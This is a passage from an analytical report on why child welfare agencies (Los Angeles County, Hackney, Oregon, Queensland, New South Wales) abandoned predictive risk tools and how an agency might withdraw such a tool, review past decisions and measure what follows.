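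The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that opposes these models, publicised the result in *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017). It called the result a 95 percent false positive rate, and others have repeated this. But the figure is the share of flags that were wrong, and the false positive rate could have been quite low. Suppose 200 of 100,000 children come to serious harm, and a tool flags 160 of them along with 4 percent of the other children. It raises 3,992 false alarms, so 96 percent of its flags are wrong even though its false positive rate is 4 percent.

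Any model that predicts deaths and near-deaths will produce many false alarms, because those outcomes are so rare. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on what an agency does with a flag. New York City reviews about 3,000 cases a year, knowing that most of its predictions of severe harm are wrong. Los Angeles County might also have found it worthwhile to take a second look at 4,000 files, if it had had enough reviewers. Opening urgent investigations into 4,000 families would have been much harder to defend.

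The black box objection is sound, but the county applied it unevenly. Nash made the same criticism of the SDM tools, but the county kept them and ordered staff to be retrained. The SDM risk assessment had rated Yonatan's family high risk in four investigations. Nash concluded that the tool seemed to have been right, which left the question of how the department had responded. A more accurate model would not have protected Yonatan if staff had treated its results the same way.

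Nash also set standards for any later attempt. The county would have to define what the model predicted and who would see the result, publish its design and arrange independent evaluation. In August 2021 it introduced a new model in three offices, and by June 2026 it had added all the others, though the last was not due to start until late summer. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, report how it performed:

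| | AURA | The new model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | A tragic outcome, such as severe abuse | Removal within two years |
| Flagged children who had that outcome | 4% | 57% |
| What a flag leads to | Never settled in use | Closer supervision of an investigation already under way |

The rise from 4 to 57 percent is weak evidence about which model predicts better, because removals are far more common than tragedies. The new model's AUC is 83 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe this as classifying 83 percent of test cases correctly, but AUC does not measure the share of cases classified correctly.

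How the county responds to a flag may matter more. A supervisor now watches a flagged investigation more closely, and an investigation is flagged when the score is in the top tenth and a child in the family is ten or younger. Deaths and near-deaths after these investigations were 23 percent lower in the pilot offices than after similar investigations elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the offices may have differed in other ways. The model's developers also wrote the report on these results, and Nash had asked for independent evaluation.

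Since July 2025 the county has also used low scores to identify investigations that staff might safely cancel. In the first five months, three offices flagged 378 of their 2,005 investigations. Staff in all three found that some flagged neglect reports plainly needed a visit. These reports had usually scored low because the family had little recorded history. Staff now read the hotline's account of the call before they consider cancelling an investigation.

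### Missing data and missing consent in Hackney

Hackney, a London borough, started using the Early Help Profiling System in 2015 to find families who might need support before their problems became serious. The system, supplied by the company Xantura, sent a caseworker an alert and a report when a family's risk crossed a threshold.

The council ended the pilot in 2019. A spokesperson told the Hackney Citizen that the expected benefits had not appeared, that less data was available than planned and that its quality varied. The system therefore could not offer insights useful enough to justify spending more. The newspaper reported in its headline that the council had been profiling families without their knowledge, and a local politician had also raised concerns about privacy and consent.

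The council's explanation is believable. A year later, What Works for Children's Social Care tested models with four English authorities, and none of the models met the organisation's threshold for success. But consent was also part of the data problem, whether or not it influenced the decision to drop the tool. The obvious way to improve a model with too little data is to collect more, and Hackney would have had to collect it about families who did not know the council was scoring them.

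### Oregon adopts one SDM tool as Queensland drops another

Oregon's hotline staff began using the Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. Its score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care or face another investigation. The developers took the idea from Allegheny County's AFST but, unlike that tool, theirs used only child welfare records. They also added a "fairness correction" meant to counter racial bias in the data.

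On 19 May 2022 the deputy director of Oregon's Department of Human Services emailed staff to say that, at the end of June, they would stop using an AI tool that helped decide child abuse cases. Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, that the deputy director mentioned "extensive analysis" and a commitment to equity. A department spokesman, Jake Sunderland, would not say what disparities had influenced the change.

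Sunderland gave a more technical reason in an email quoted in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*. The department had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process and was adopting SDM, which works from facts about the particular family. SDM could not incorporate a score based on aggregate child welfare data. Sunderland denied that biased results were the reason and denied any connection with recent press coverage.

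That coverage was the Associated Press's April story about racial disparities in Allegheny County's scores. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, contacted the department about bias after the story appeared. When the tool ended, he said he was glad that officials had taken his concerns seriously. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) also treats the story as an influence and puts the decision two weeks after it. The interval was at least 19 days, which is still short enough to suspect that the story influenced the decision.

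The 2021 decision is good evidence for the department's account, because it came before the story. Incompatibility is a weaker argument. Oregon could have shown staff the score next to the SDM result, much as one Los Angeles office now checks the SDM hotline tool alongside a computed score. Most likely, the department was already committed to SDM, and the publicity gave it little reason to find a new use for the old score.

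A second Oregon model, meant to help staff decide when children in foster care could return to their families, had been on hold for months because of inadequate data, and Sunderland did not expect it to resume soon. The department had considered three more models, including one to predict death and severe injury, but never built them. It was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years, and projects that take years to test rarely do well with such high turnover.

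Queensland stopped using its Family Risk Evaluation, a points-based Structured Decision Making (SDM) form, in the same year that Oregon moved to SDM. Branco's *Queensland Child Safety Department Ditches 'Racially Biased' Screening Tool* reports that the authorities "quietly ditched" the form after a Queensland expert's preliminary findings on its accuracy for Indigenous and other children. These were probably early results from Jenkins and Tilbury's study, which found far more false alarms among Indigenous children.

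A news report linked Queensland's decision to drop the form to bias, but the department may have had other reasons too. The form predicted poorly for everyone, and Gillingham had found years earlier that staff did not use it to make decisions, so the department lost little by dropping it. Queensland kept other SDM forms, including the safety assessment.

Oregon and Queensland could both have been right, because their tools had different purposes. Oregon adopted a tool for deciding whether a report calls for an investigation, while Queensland dropped a form that added up points to predict what would happen to a family. But Oregon expected its new process to be more equitable, and Queensland's results were a reason to check this by comparing errors across racial groups.

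### The types of failure

Most of these tools failed in more than one way:

| Type of failure | Clearest case | What happened there | Also seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction | Illinois | High-profile deaths came with little warning | Queensland |
| Unusable output | Los Angeles | 22 false flags for every correct one | Illinois |
| Unequal error | Queensland | More false alarms among Indigenous children | Possibly Oregon |
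| Data gaps | Hackney | Records were too limited and uneven | Illinois, Oregon's reunification model |
| Lost public consent | New Zealand | Critics and then a minister rejected the plan | Hackney |
| Misfit with practice | Oregon | The score had no place in the new screening process | Queensland |

Testing a tool on old cases can reveal poor predictions, many false alarms, unequal errors and gaps in the data. Los Angeles found its tool's problem this way, as did Japan with its unreleased national tool. Illinois learned of its tool's problem from live cases, after children had died. New Zealand's government could not have learned from an accuracy test whether the public would accept scoring babies, so it needed to settle that question before paying for a model.

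### Whether bad results or outside pressure ends a tool

Redden and colleagues looked for paused and cancelled systems across all public services in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 by September 2020 and recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. These were the most common:

| Factor | Systems, of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
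| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor but appeared in only half the cases. Including the less common factors, the total is 147, or about 2.4 per system, so bad results and outside pressure often occurred together. In Illinois, for example, the tool missed high-profile deaths, and the Chicago Tribune questioned how the department had awarded the contract.

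The press seems to matter more once a tool is in use. Critical coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 cancellations that came after a system had gone live, compared with seven of the other 30. An agency can abandon an unfinished project without much explanation, but a working tool has contracts, staff and managers tied to it, and the agency may not give it up until someone embarrasses it. Reporters also have more to investigate once a tool has affected people.

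Legal action is less important for child welfare than the table suggests. In nine of the 19 legal cases, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing, sometimes before the police had started using it. No court ended the use of any of the six child welfare tools.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, in fields from policing to chatbots. In the typical sequence they describe, people discover that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence, publicise it and get a response from the owner, who then decides whether to repair or end the system. Twenty-four of the 40 systems ended, most by the owner's choice. Courts and regulators took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to settle a case about an algorithm that had cut home care.

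Owners withdrew consumer products faster than systems that agencies use on people who may not know about them. This helps explain why pressure on child welfare tools tends to come from researchers and reporters, and seldom from the families with the most at stake. Ending a tool usually did not help those families, because owners did not revisit past decisions. Johnson and colleagues knew of no closed child welfare investigations that Oregon had reopened.

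But this study can't show how often outside pressure is decisive. Johnson and colleagues defined abandonment as a response to harm or potential harm, and chose cases with enough public material to build a timeline. A tool that an agency dropped because it was useless, without any protest, would rarely qualify. The researchers also relied on public sources, and few of the tools' owners had explained their decisions.

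Among the six child welfare tools, poor results were enough to stop pilots and tests, while tools in everyday use tended to last until somebody outside the agency drew attention to them. Los Angeles would almost certainly have stopped without pressure from critics, because its own test had gone badly and ended years before the public heard the result. Hackney probably would have stopped too, but New Zealand might well have gone ahead with its study. Queensland had used its form for years with staff who did not believe in it, until an outside researcher counted its errors by race. It is harder to say what Illinois and Oregon would have done without critics.

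### Tools that end without an explanation

The public record makes this pattern look stronger than it is, because a tool that ends quietly leaves little for a researcher to find. A survey by the American Civil Liberties Union gives some idea of how many are missing. Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, searched news coverage, suppliers' websites, public records requests and the reports that states send to the federal government. By 2021 they could confirm that US child welfare agencies had dropped seven predictive tools:

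| Place | Tool | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Rapid Safety Feedback | Poor predictions |
| Alaska | Rapid Safety Feedback | Difficulties in implementation and "questionable results" |
| Ohio | Rapid Safety Feedback | The state wanted to review a wider range of cases |
| Louisiana | Rapid Safety Feedback | None given |
| Oklahoma County | Rapid Safety Feedback | None given |
| Los Angeles County | AURA | False alarms and lack of transparency |
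| Wisconsin | A model of which children would return to care | The federal project that paid for it ended |

No agency on this list cited protest, a lawsuit or racial bias as a reason for stopping. Redden and colleagues counted only five child protection cases worldwide, and Illinois and Los Angeles appear to be the only American ones, so they missed at least Alaska, Louisiana and Wisconsin, which had all stopped using their tools before the search ended. If the missing cases resemble those on this list, agencies drop more tools because of weak results, awkward software and expired funding than the published studies suggest, and fewer because of public campaigns.

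The list of seven is incomplete. Samant and colleagues found ten more tools that agencies had developed but never used, or that had disappeared from public sources. Connecticut, Nevada and Tennessee had all worked with Eckerd, but its website later stopped listing them. A state's name could disappear because the tool failed, a grant ran out or someone redesigned the page.

Agencies have their own reasons to say little about why they stopped using a tool. An official who blames poor data or incompatible software avoids admitting that the tool treated some families unfairly, which could invite lawsuits. Critics have the opposite incentive, because if they appear to have forced an agency to drop one tool, they will find it easier to challenge the next. People may also not want to talk to researchers. When Redden and colleagues approached four people about the Illinois contract, two declined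 and two never replied.

The lack of records also lets other agencies repeat a mistake. Indiana started using Rapid Safety Feedback in January 2018, the month after Illinois announced it was dropping the tool, and was still using it in 2021. Indiana may have had better data than Illinois or used the scores more sensibly. Redden and colleagues want any agency that proposes a tool to explain publicly how it has dealt with the failures of earlier ones, but agencies can't learn from Louisiana's decision because the state gave no public reason for it.

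## How to take a tool out of use

In August 2023 executives at the New South Wales Department of Communities and Justice decided to stop using the state's points-based risk form, but caseworkers kept using it until 12 September 2024. According to the NSW Ombudsman, the change took a year because so many other rules depended on the form's ratings. In the 2023–24 financial year, most of which fell after the decision, caseworkers saw 24,234 children for assessments that normally included the form. An agency can avoid much of this delay by planning a tool's withdrawal before introducing it.

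### Fixing the stop criteria in advance

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that debates about government AI focus on whether to build or use a tool, and neglect when and how to stop. They want officials to set "go/no-go" criteria in advance. Where a wrong result could lead to a child's death, they want the agency to be able to scale back or stop a tool quickly if it can't confirm that the tool works, or that the public accepts it.

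In Japan, the reluctance to stop has been blamed on officials' fear for their careers and the assumption that government makes no mistakes. New South Wales also kept using a doubtful tool. The department had no suitable data of its own when it introduced the risk form, so it used a version based on Californian families and planned to recalibrate it after two years. It never did, "for reasons not known", according to an internal report. Missing the date had no consequences, and caseworkers scored families with Californian weights for thirteen years.

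Stop criteria work better if they take effect automatically, because then nobody has to volunteer to end a colleague's project. The short set below is an example for a tool that rates families. Its thresholds are invented, and a small county would need wider ones because a few children can change its rates a lot.

| Subject | Pause the tool if | End its use if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | A fault moves more than 1% of families in a weekly sample across a cut-off | Nobody has fixed the fault within 30 days |
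| Missed children | The false negative rate is above 40% two quarters in a row | Recalibration has not brought it below 40% within a year |
| Unequal errors | False positive rates for two groups differ by more than 10 points over a year | The gap is still above 10 points a year later |
| Independent test on local cases | Nobody has published one within 24 months of launch | Nobody has published one within 30 months |
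| Use by staff | Staff reject more than half of the high ratings two quarters in a row | A file review finds that staff were mostly right |
| Public acceptance | A partner with a formal oversight role withdraws | The agency and the partner have not agreed terms within six months |

Queensland's form would have failed the tests on missed children, unequal errors and use by staff. New South Wales would have had to pause its form in 2013 because it had no independent test. The department says a study that year found that the form "validly classified families", but the supplier did the study, which is unpublished.

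Any senior manager on duty should be able to pause a tool. Only one named official outside the project team should be able to restart it, with written reasons, and the same official should decide whether to end its use. The agency should find out early whether a minister also has to approve the change. In New South Wales, the department obtained ministerial approval in February 2024 to develop a replacement, six months after its executives made their decision. The replacement was approved in April.

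### What a pause has to disconnect

An agency can pause a hotline score by hiding it, because staff still have the caller's account and the family's records. The New South Wales rating was harder to remove because other decisions depended on it:

- From August 2012 the form's manual contained a matrix that turned ratings into findings that a child needed care and protection.
- The case system let a caseworker close a case on the ground that the child did not need care and protection only if the risk was low or moderate and the safety result was "safe".
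- The rating helped determine which family preservation services, which support families so that children can stay at home, would accept a family.
- For some of those services, the department's rule was to close the case after two reassessments at "medium".

An agency should list these connections before launch and add to the list whenever someone writes a new rule around the tool. It can then prepare a temporary substitute for each. In New South Wales, caseworkers could have kept collecting facts under the form's headings while managers ignored the total and wrote their own reasons in the case notes. In about September 2022, the supplier, Evident Change, recommended separating the rating from the care and protection finding. The department did so two years later.

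A pause like that would have been clumsy, and managers untrained in the legal test would have applied it unevenly. But without it, caseworkers spent another year using ratings that the department's executives had already decided to abandon.

### The replacement in New South Wales

The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *An interim approach to assessing risk in child protection* (2024) describes the Family Based Assessment, which was developed from the old form but has 13 unweighted questions and produces no score or risk level. The caseworker considers how the behaviour of each adult caring for a child affects that child, and what strengths and support the family has. For the mother of four in the invented case, a drinking problem that ended five years ago no longer adds a point. The caseworker would ask whether it still affects the children, and who could look after them when she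 goes out.

A separate record states whether each child is in need of care and protection, and why. Staff make that decision using the Family Based Assessment and the SDM safety assessment, which the NSW Department of Communities and Justice kept after revising its definition of danger from domestic violence. The department explained the consequences of the decision to partner services in October 2024. If the child is not in need, the department stops working with the family and can't require the parents to do anything. If the child is in need, the department can require a parent to attend a service. It must then keep working with the family, or make sure that a family preservation service has engaged them before it closes the case.

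A casework manager still approves each assessment, but this is harder without a score because the manager has to follow the caseworker's reasoning. The department promised caseworkers and managers extra training and supervision, a new manual and coaching from specialists, and it was changing its course for new caseworkers. Staff needed this help, since someone hired in 2012 might never have judged a family's future risk without a form that added up the points. An internal study had also found in 2019 that some staff were so afraid of making a wrong decision that they relied on the tools to tell them what to do.

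Aboriginal organisations did not design the replacement. *Reviewing Implementation of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Child Placement Principle* (2026), by SNAICC, the national body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, reports that AbSec and the Aboriginal Legal Service refused to endorse the department's wider project on its assessment tools. They objected that Aboriginal people were not leading the project and that it did not abolish SDM entirely. The department describes the new assessment as interim, for use while it designs a permanent one with both organisations.

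### What Queensland kept

Queensland stopped using its risk form in August 2022. Queensland Child Safety's practice guide from the same month, *Assess harm and risk of harm* (2022), tells staff that no checklist or formula suits every situation. Caseworkers still predict how likely and how severe future harm is, but they now work through four stages to reach a professional judgement instead of adding up points.

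Under government policy, Queensland still uses Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools to assess immediate safety and the strengths and needs of children and parents. New South Wales also kept other SDM tools when it withdrew its risk form. In November 2025 it was still using them to guide people who must report abuse, to screen reports, to assess safety and to decide whether a child in care can go home.

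Both states dropped the form that scored future risk and kept the checklist for immediate danger. That is reasonable, since a caseworker visiting a home needs a reminder of what to look for, but it doesn't show that the checklist works well. Researchers at the University of Melbourne recommended in 2015 that an independent evaluator validate the New South Wales safety and risk assessments, and by February 2026 nobody had done so.

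### Telling services, courts and families

The New South Wales department held information sessions for family preservation services on 26 and 27 August 2024, about two weeks before the change. That left very little time for organisations that had used the old risk levels to decide which families to accept. The department also gave the services a table translating those levels into the new findings, which was practical but could encourage people to keep thinking in the old levels. It did not update the programmes' guidelines, because it was already preparing to recommission the services.

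The agency should notify courts separately, because a judge may be reading a report that cites one of the tool's old ratings. The notice should name the tool, say when it was used and list its known faults. The agency should also search its pending court cases for reports that relied on the tool's ratings and file a new assessment in each of those cases. It should give families' lawyers the same information at the same time.

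An agency that withdraws a tool has to state exactly which tool it has stopped using. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's public web page *Keeping Aboriginal children with their families* states that in 2024 the department stopped using "an assessment tool called Structured Decision Making" (SDM). A parent who read this might not realise that caseworkers still use an SDM safety assessment when they consider removing a child. The NSW Ombudsman made a similar mistake when it wrote that Queensland "ceased using SDM tools" in 2022.

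### What stays behind after the tool has gone

New South Wales gave caseworkers 60 days to finish risk assessments they had already started, and did not automatically reassess families with open cases. A family that a caseworker had rated high risk in August could therefore remain under supervision partly because of a withdrawn form. The department normally reviews such cases every 90 days, so the problem should have been temporary for most families.

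Old ratings stay in closed files long after a tool is withdrawn. When somebody reports a family again, staff have to check the history of the child, the siblings and the parents. A "very high" rating from 2019 can look like an established fact about a mother, particularly to a caseworker who joined after 2024 and never learned how the form worked. The agency should attach a warning to every old rating, with the reason the tool was withdrawn and an instruction not to use the rating as evidence of present risk.

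A past removal can also affect decisions about a parent's next child. Until New South Wales changed its law in 2022, evidence that a parent's child had already been removed created a presumption in court that another child needed care and protection. Even now, the earlier removal stays in the family's history, so if an inflated rating contributed to it, the error can influence a caseworker years later.

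The hardest part of withdrawing a tool is dealing with its effects on children already in care. Caseworkers still use the SDM restoration assessment, last updated in 2018, to help decide whether a child can go home. A child who entered care partly because of the old SDM risk form may therefore need a good result from another SDM tool to leave.

### Reviewing past decisions

By early December 2026, neither state appeared to have published a review of decisions its staff had made using the withdrawn risk forms. In New South Wales, the state auditor's June 2025 deadline for counting unnecessary removals had passed. The NSW Government signed a partnership agreement with AbSec and the Aboriginal Legal Service in May 2025. Its *Landmark partnership with Aboriginal peak bodies to keep children safe* promises transparency and shared decisions about reform, but not a review of past removals.

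In February 2026 the NSW Ombudsman found that the department's failure to evaluate its SDM tools properly for more than a decade amounted to maladministration. But the investigation did not judge any individual family's case, so no parent received a new decision from it.

The department could reasonably object that a rating never removed a child by itself, and that reading old files would take caseworkers away from reports nobody has investigated. It could meet much of this objection by hiring outside readers and starting where a new decision would matter most:

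1. **Children at home after a low or medium rating.** If the caseworker recorded serious concerns before closing the case, someone should check on the child now. A review that looked only for needless removals would miss these children.
2. **Open cases with a high rating.** A caseworker should reassess the family without the score and close the case if no other reason for supervision remains.
3. **Children in care whose first safety result was "safe" or "safe with a plan".** The risk rating is more likely to have mattered for them than for children whom a caseworker found in immediate danger.
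4. **Other removals and closed cases.** A random sample can show how common the problem was.

Suppose 6,000 children entered care while a tool was in use. Outside reviewers read a random 400 of their files and conclude that 24 children, or 6 percent, would probably have stayed home without the tool's rating. The estimate for all 6,000 is 360 children, with a 95 percent interval of about 220 to 500. The government can use this estimate to decide how much money and staff time to set aside, but the sample identifies only 24 of the children, so someone has to read the other 5,600 files to find the rest.

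Finding that a removal was wrong also doesn't settle where the child should live now. A sudden move may badly hurt a ten-year-old who has lived with the same foster carers since the age of two. The family might instead need regular contact, a lawyer to ask the court for the child's return, a corrected record or compensation. The agency should offer these without making the parents prove how the form's points affected the decision, because the agency holds that evidence.

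### Keeping the records and publishing the lessons

Before switching off the tool, the agency should save its exact version, its weights and manual, every family's answers and result, all overrides, and the rules that depended on the ratings. Everyday users should lose access to the tool, while courts, auditors and families keep access to the records. If privacy law sets a date for deleting records, the agency has to finish reviewing past decisions before then.

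The agency should also get any unfinished research from the supplier. By November 2023 New South Wales had spent A$1.5 million on Evident Change's review of its tools, but the supplier had not completed its validation study of the risk form. Even partial results might help reviewers understand which families the form rated incorrectly.

The last step is to publish an account of what happened. It should name the tool, explain the evidence against it, say who decided to stop using it, give the number of families it may have affected, and list any related tools still in use. In New South Wales, SNAICC found that the department had removed references on its website to its project on reviewing the tools.

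Agencies in other fields neglect this step too. Yoo and colleagues note that the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool used in suicide prevention without documenting the lessons. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the federal agencies it examined were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and officials at four of them said their policies didn't require it. A child welfare agency could solve this by refusing to close a project's budget until the named official has signed the public account.

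### Whether staff decide better without the tool

Staff may do no better without a faulty tool. Before 2010, child protection staff in New South Wales relied on professional judgement with little written guidance. The department considered structured tools in 2005 but didn't know how often its own staff were wrong, so it had nothing to compare the tools with. The NSW Ombudsman warned that judgement alone can also be inconsistent and racially biased, and still thinks well-designed structured tools are worth testing. In the 2009 trial, three quarters of the caseworkers said the safety and risk assessments made their job easier.

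The risk of withdrawing a tool hastily depends on how much the tool was helping. Queensland lost little when it withdrew its form, but if a county dropped a model like Larimer's after one negative newspaper story, more children might be injured. If the fault lies in one rule, such as a default to investigate, the agency may be able to suspend that rule and keep the score.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Family Based Assessment. In 2024–25, the department found 4,639 children to be in need of care and protection and listed another 950 under "was in need". It didn't record these findings separately in earlier years, so the figures can't show whether the new approach brings more or fewer children under the department's supervision.

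Removals were already falling before the department withdrew the form, so a later fall would not be enough to show that the new assessment reduced them. According to SNAICC, 7.0 of every 1,000 Aboriginal children in the state entered care in 2022–23 and 5.4 in 2023–24. The rate for non-Indigenous children fell from 0.7 to 0.5. SNAICC suspects that an overstretched department was acting on fewer cases rather than helping families better.

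A planned comparison period would give a much better measure of how withdrawing a tool affects children. An agency with 40 offices could withdraw the tool from ten of them each quarter, in random order, and compare those offices with the ones still using it. A new law or a staff shortage would then affect both groups, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the withdrawal. Researchers would track injuries in hospital records, confirmed abuse and removals, and report them separately for Aboriginal and other children.

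If the agency has good evidence that the tool harms one group, it can't justify using it on those families for another year to get cleaner data. It should withdraw the tool everywhere, then have researchers complete the old form for a random sample of new cases without showing caseworkers the result. This would show which families the two methods treat differently and what happened to them afterwards, but not what would have happened if caseworkers had followed the form.

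The agency can test consistency sooner by asking two caseworkers to assess the same written cases separately. Suppose they agree on 75 percent of 200 cases, and each finds 30 percent of the children in need. Two people guessing at those rates would agree 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

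Here κ is (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If caseworkers using the old form had agreed on 85 percent of the same cases, with the same share in need, κ would have been 0.64. A family's result would then depend more on which caseworker visited under the new method than under the old form. The agency might still prefer the new method if the old form had been consistently wrong about Aboriginal families, but it would need the outcome records to know whether that was true.
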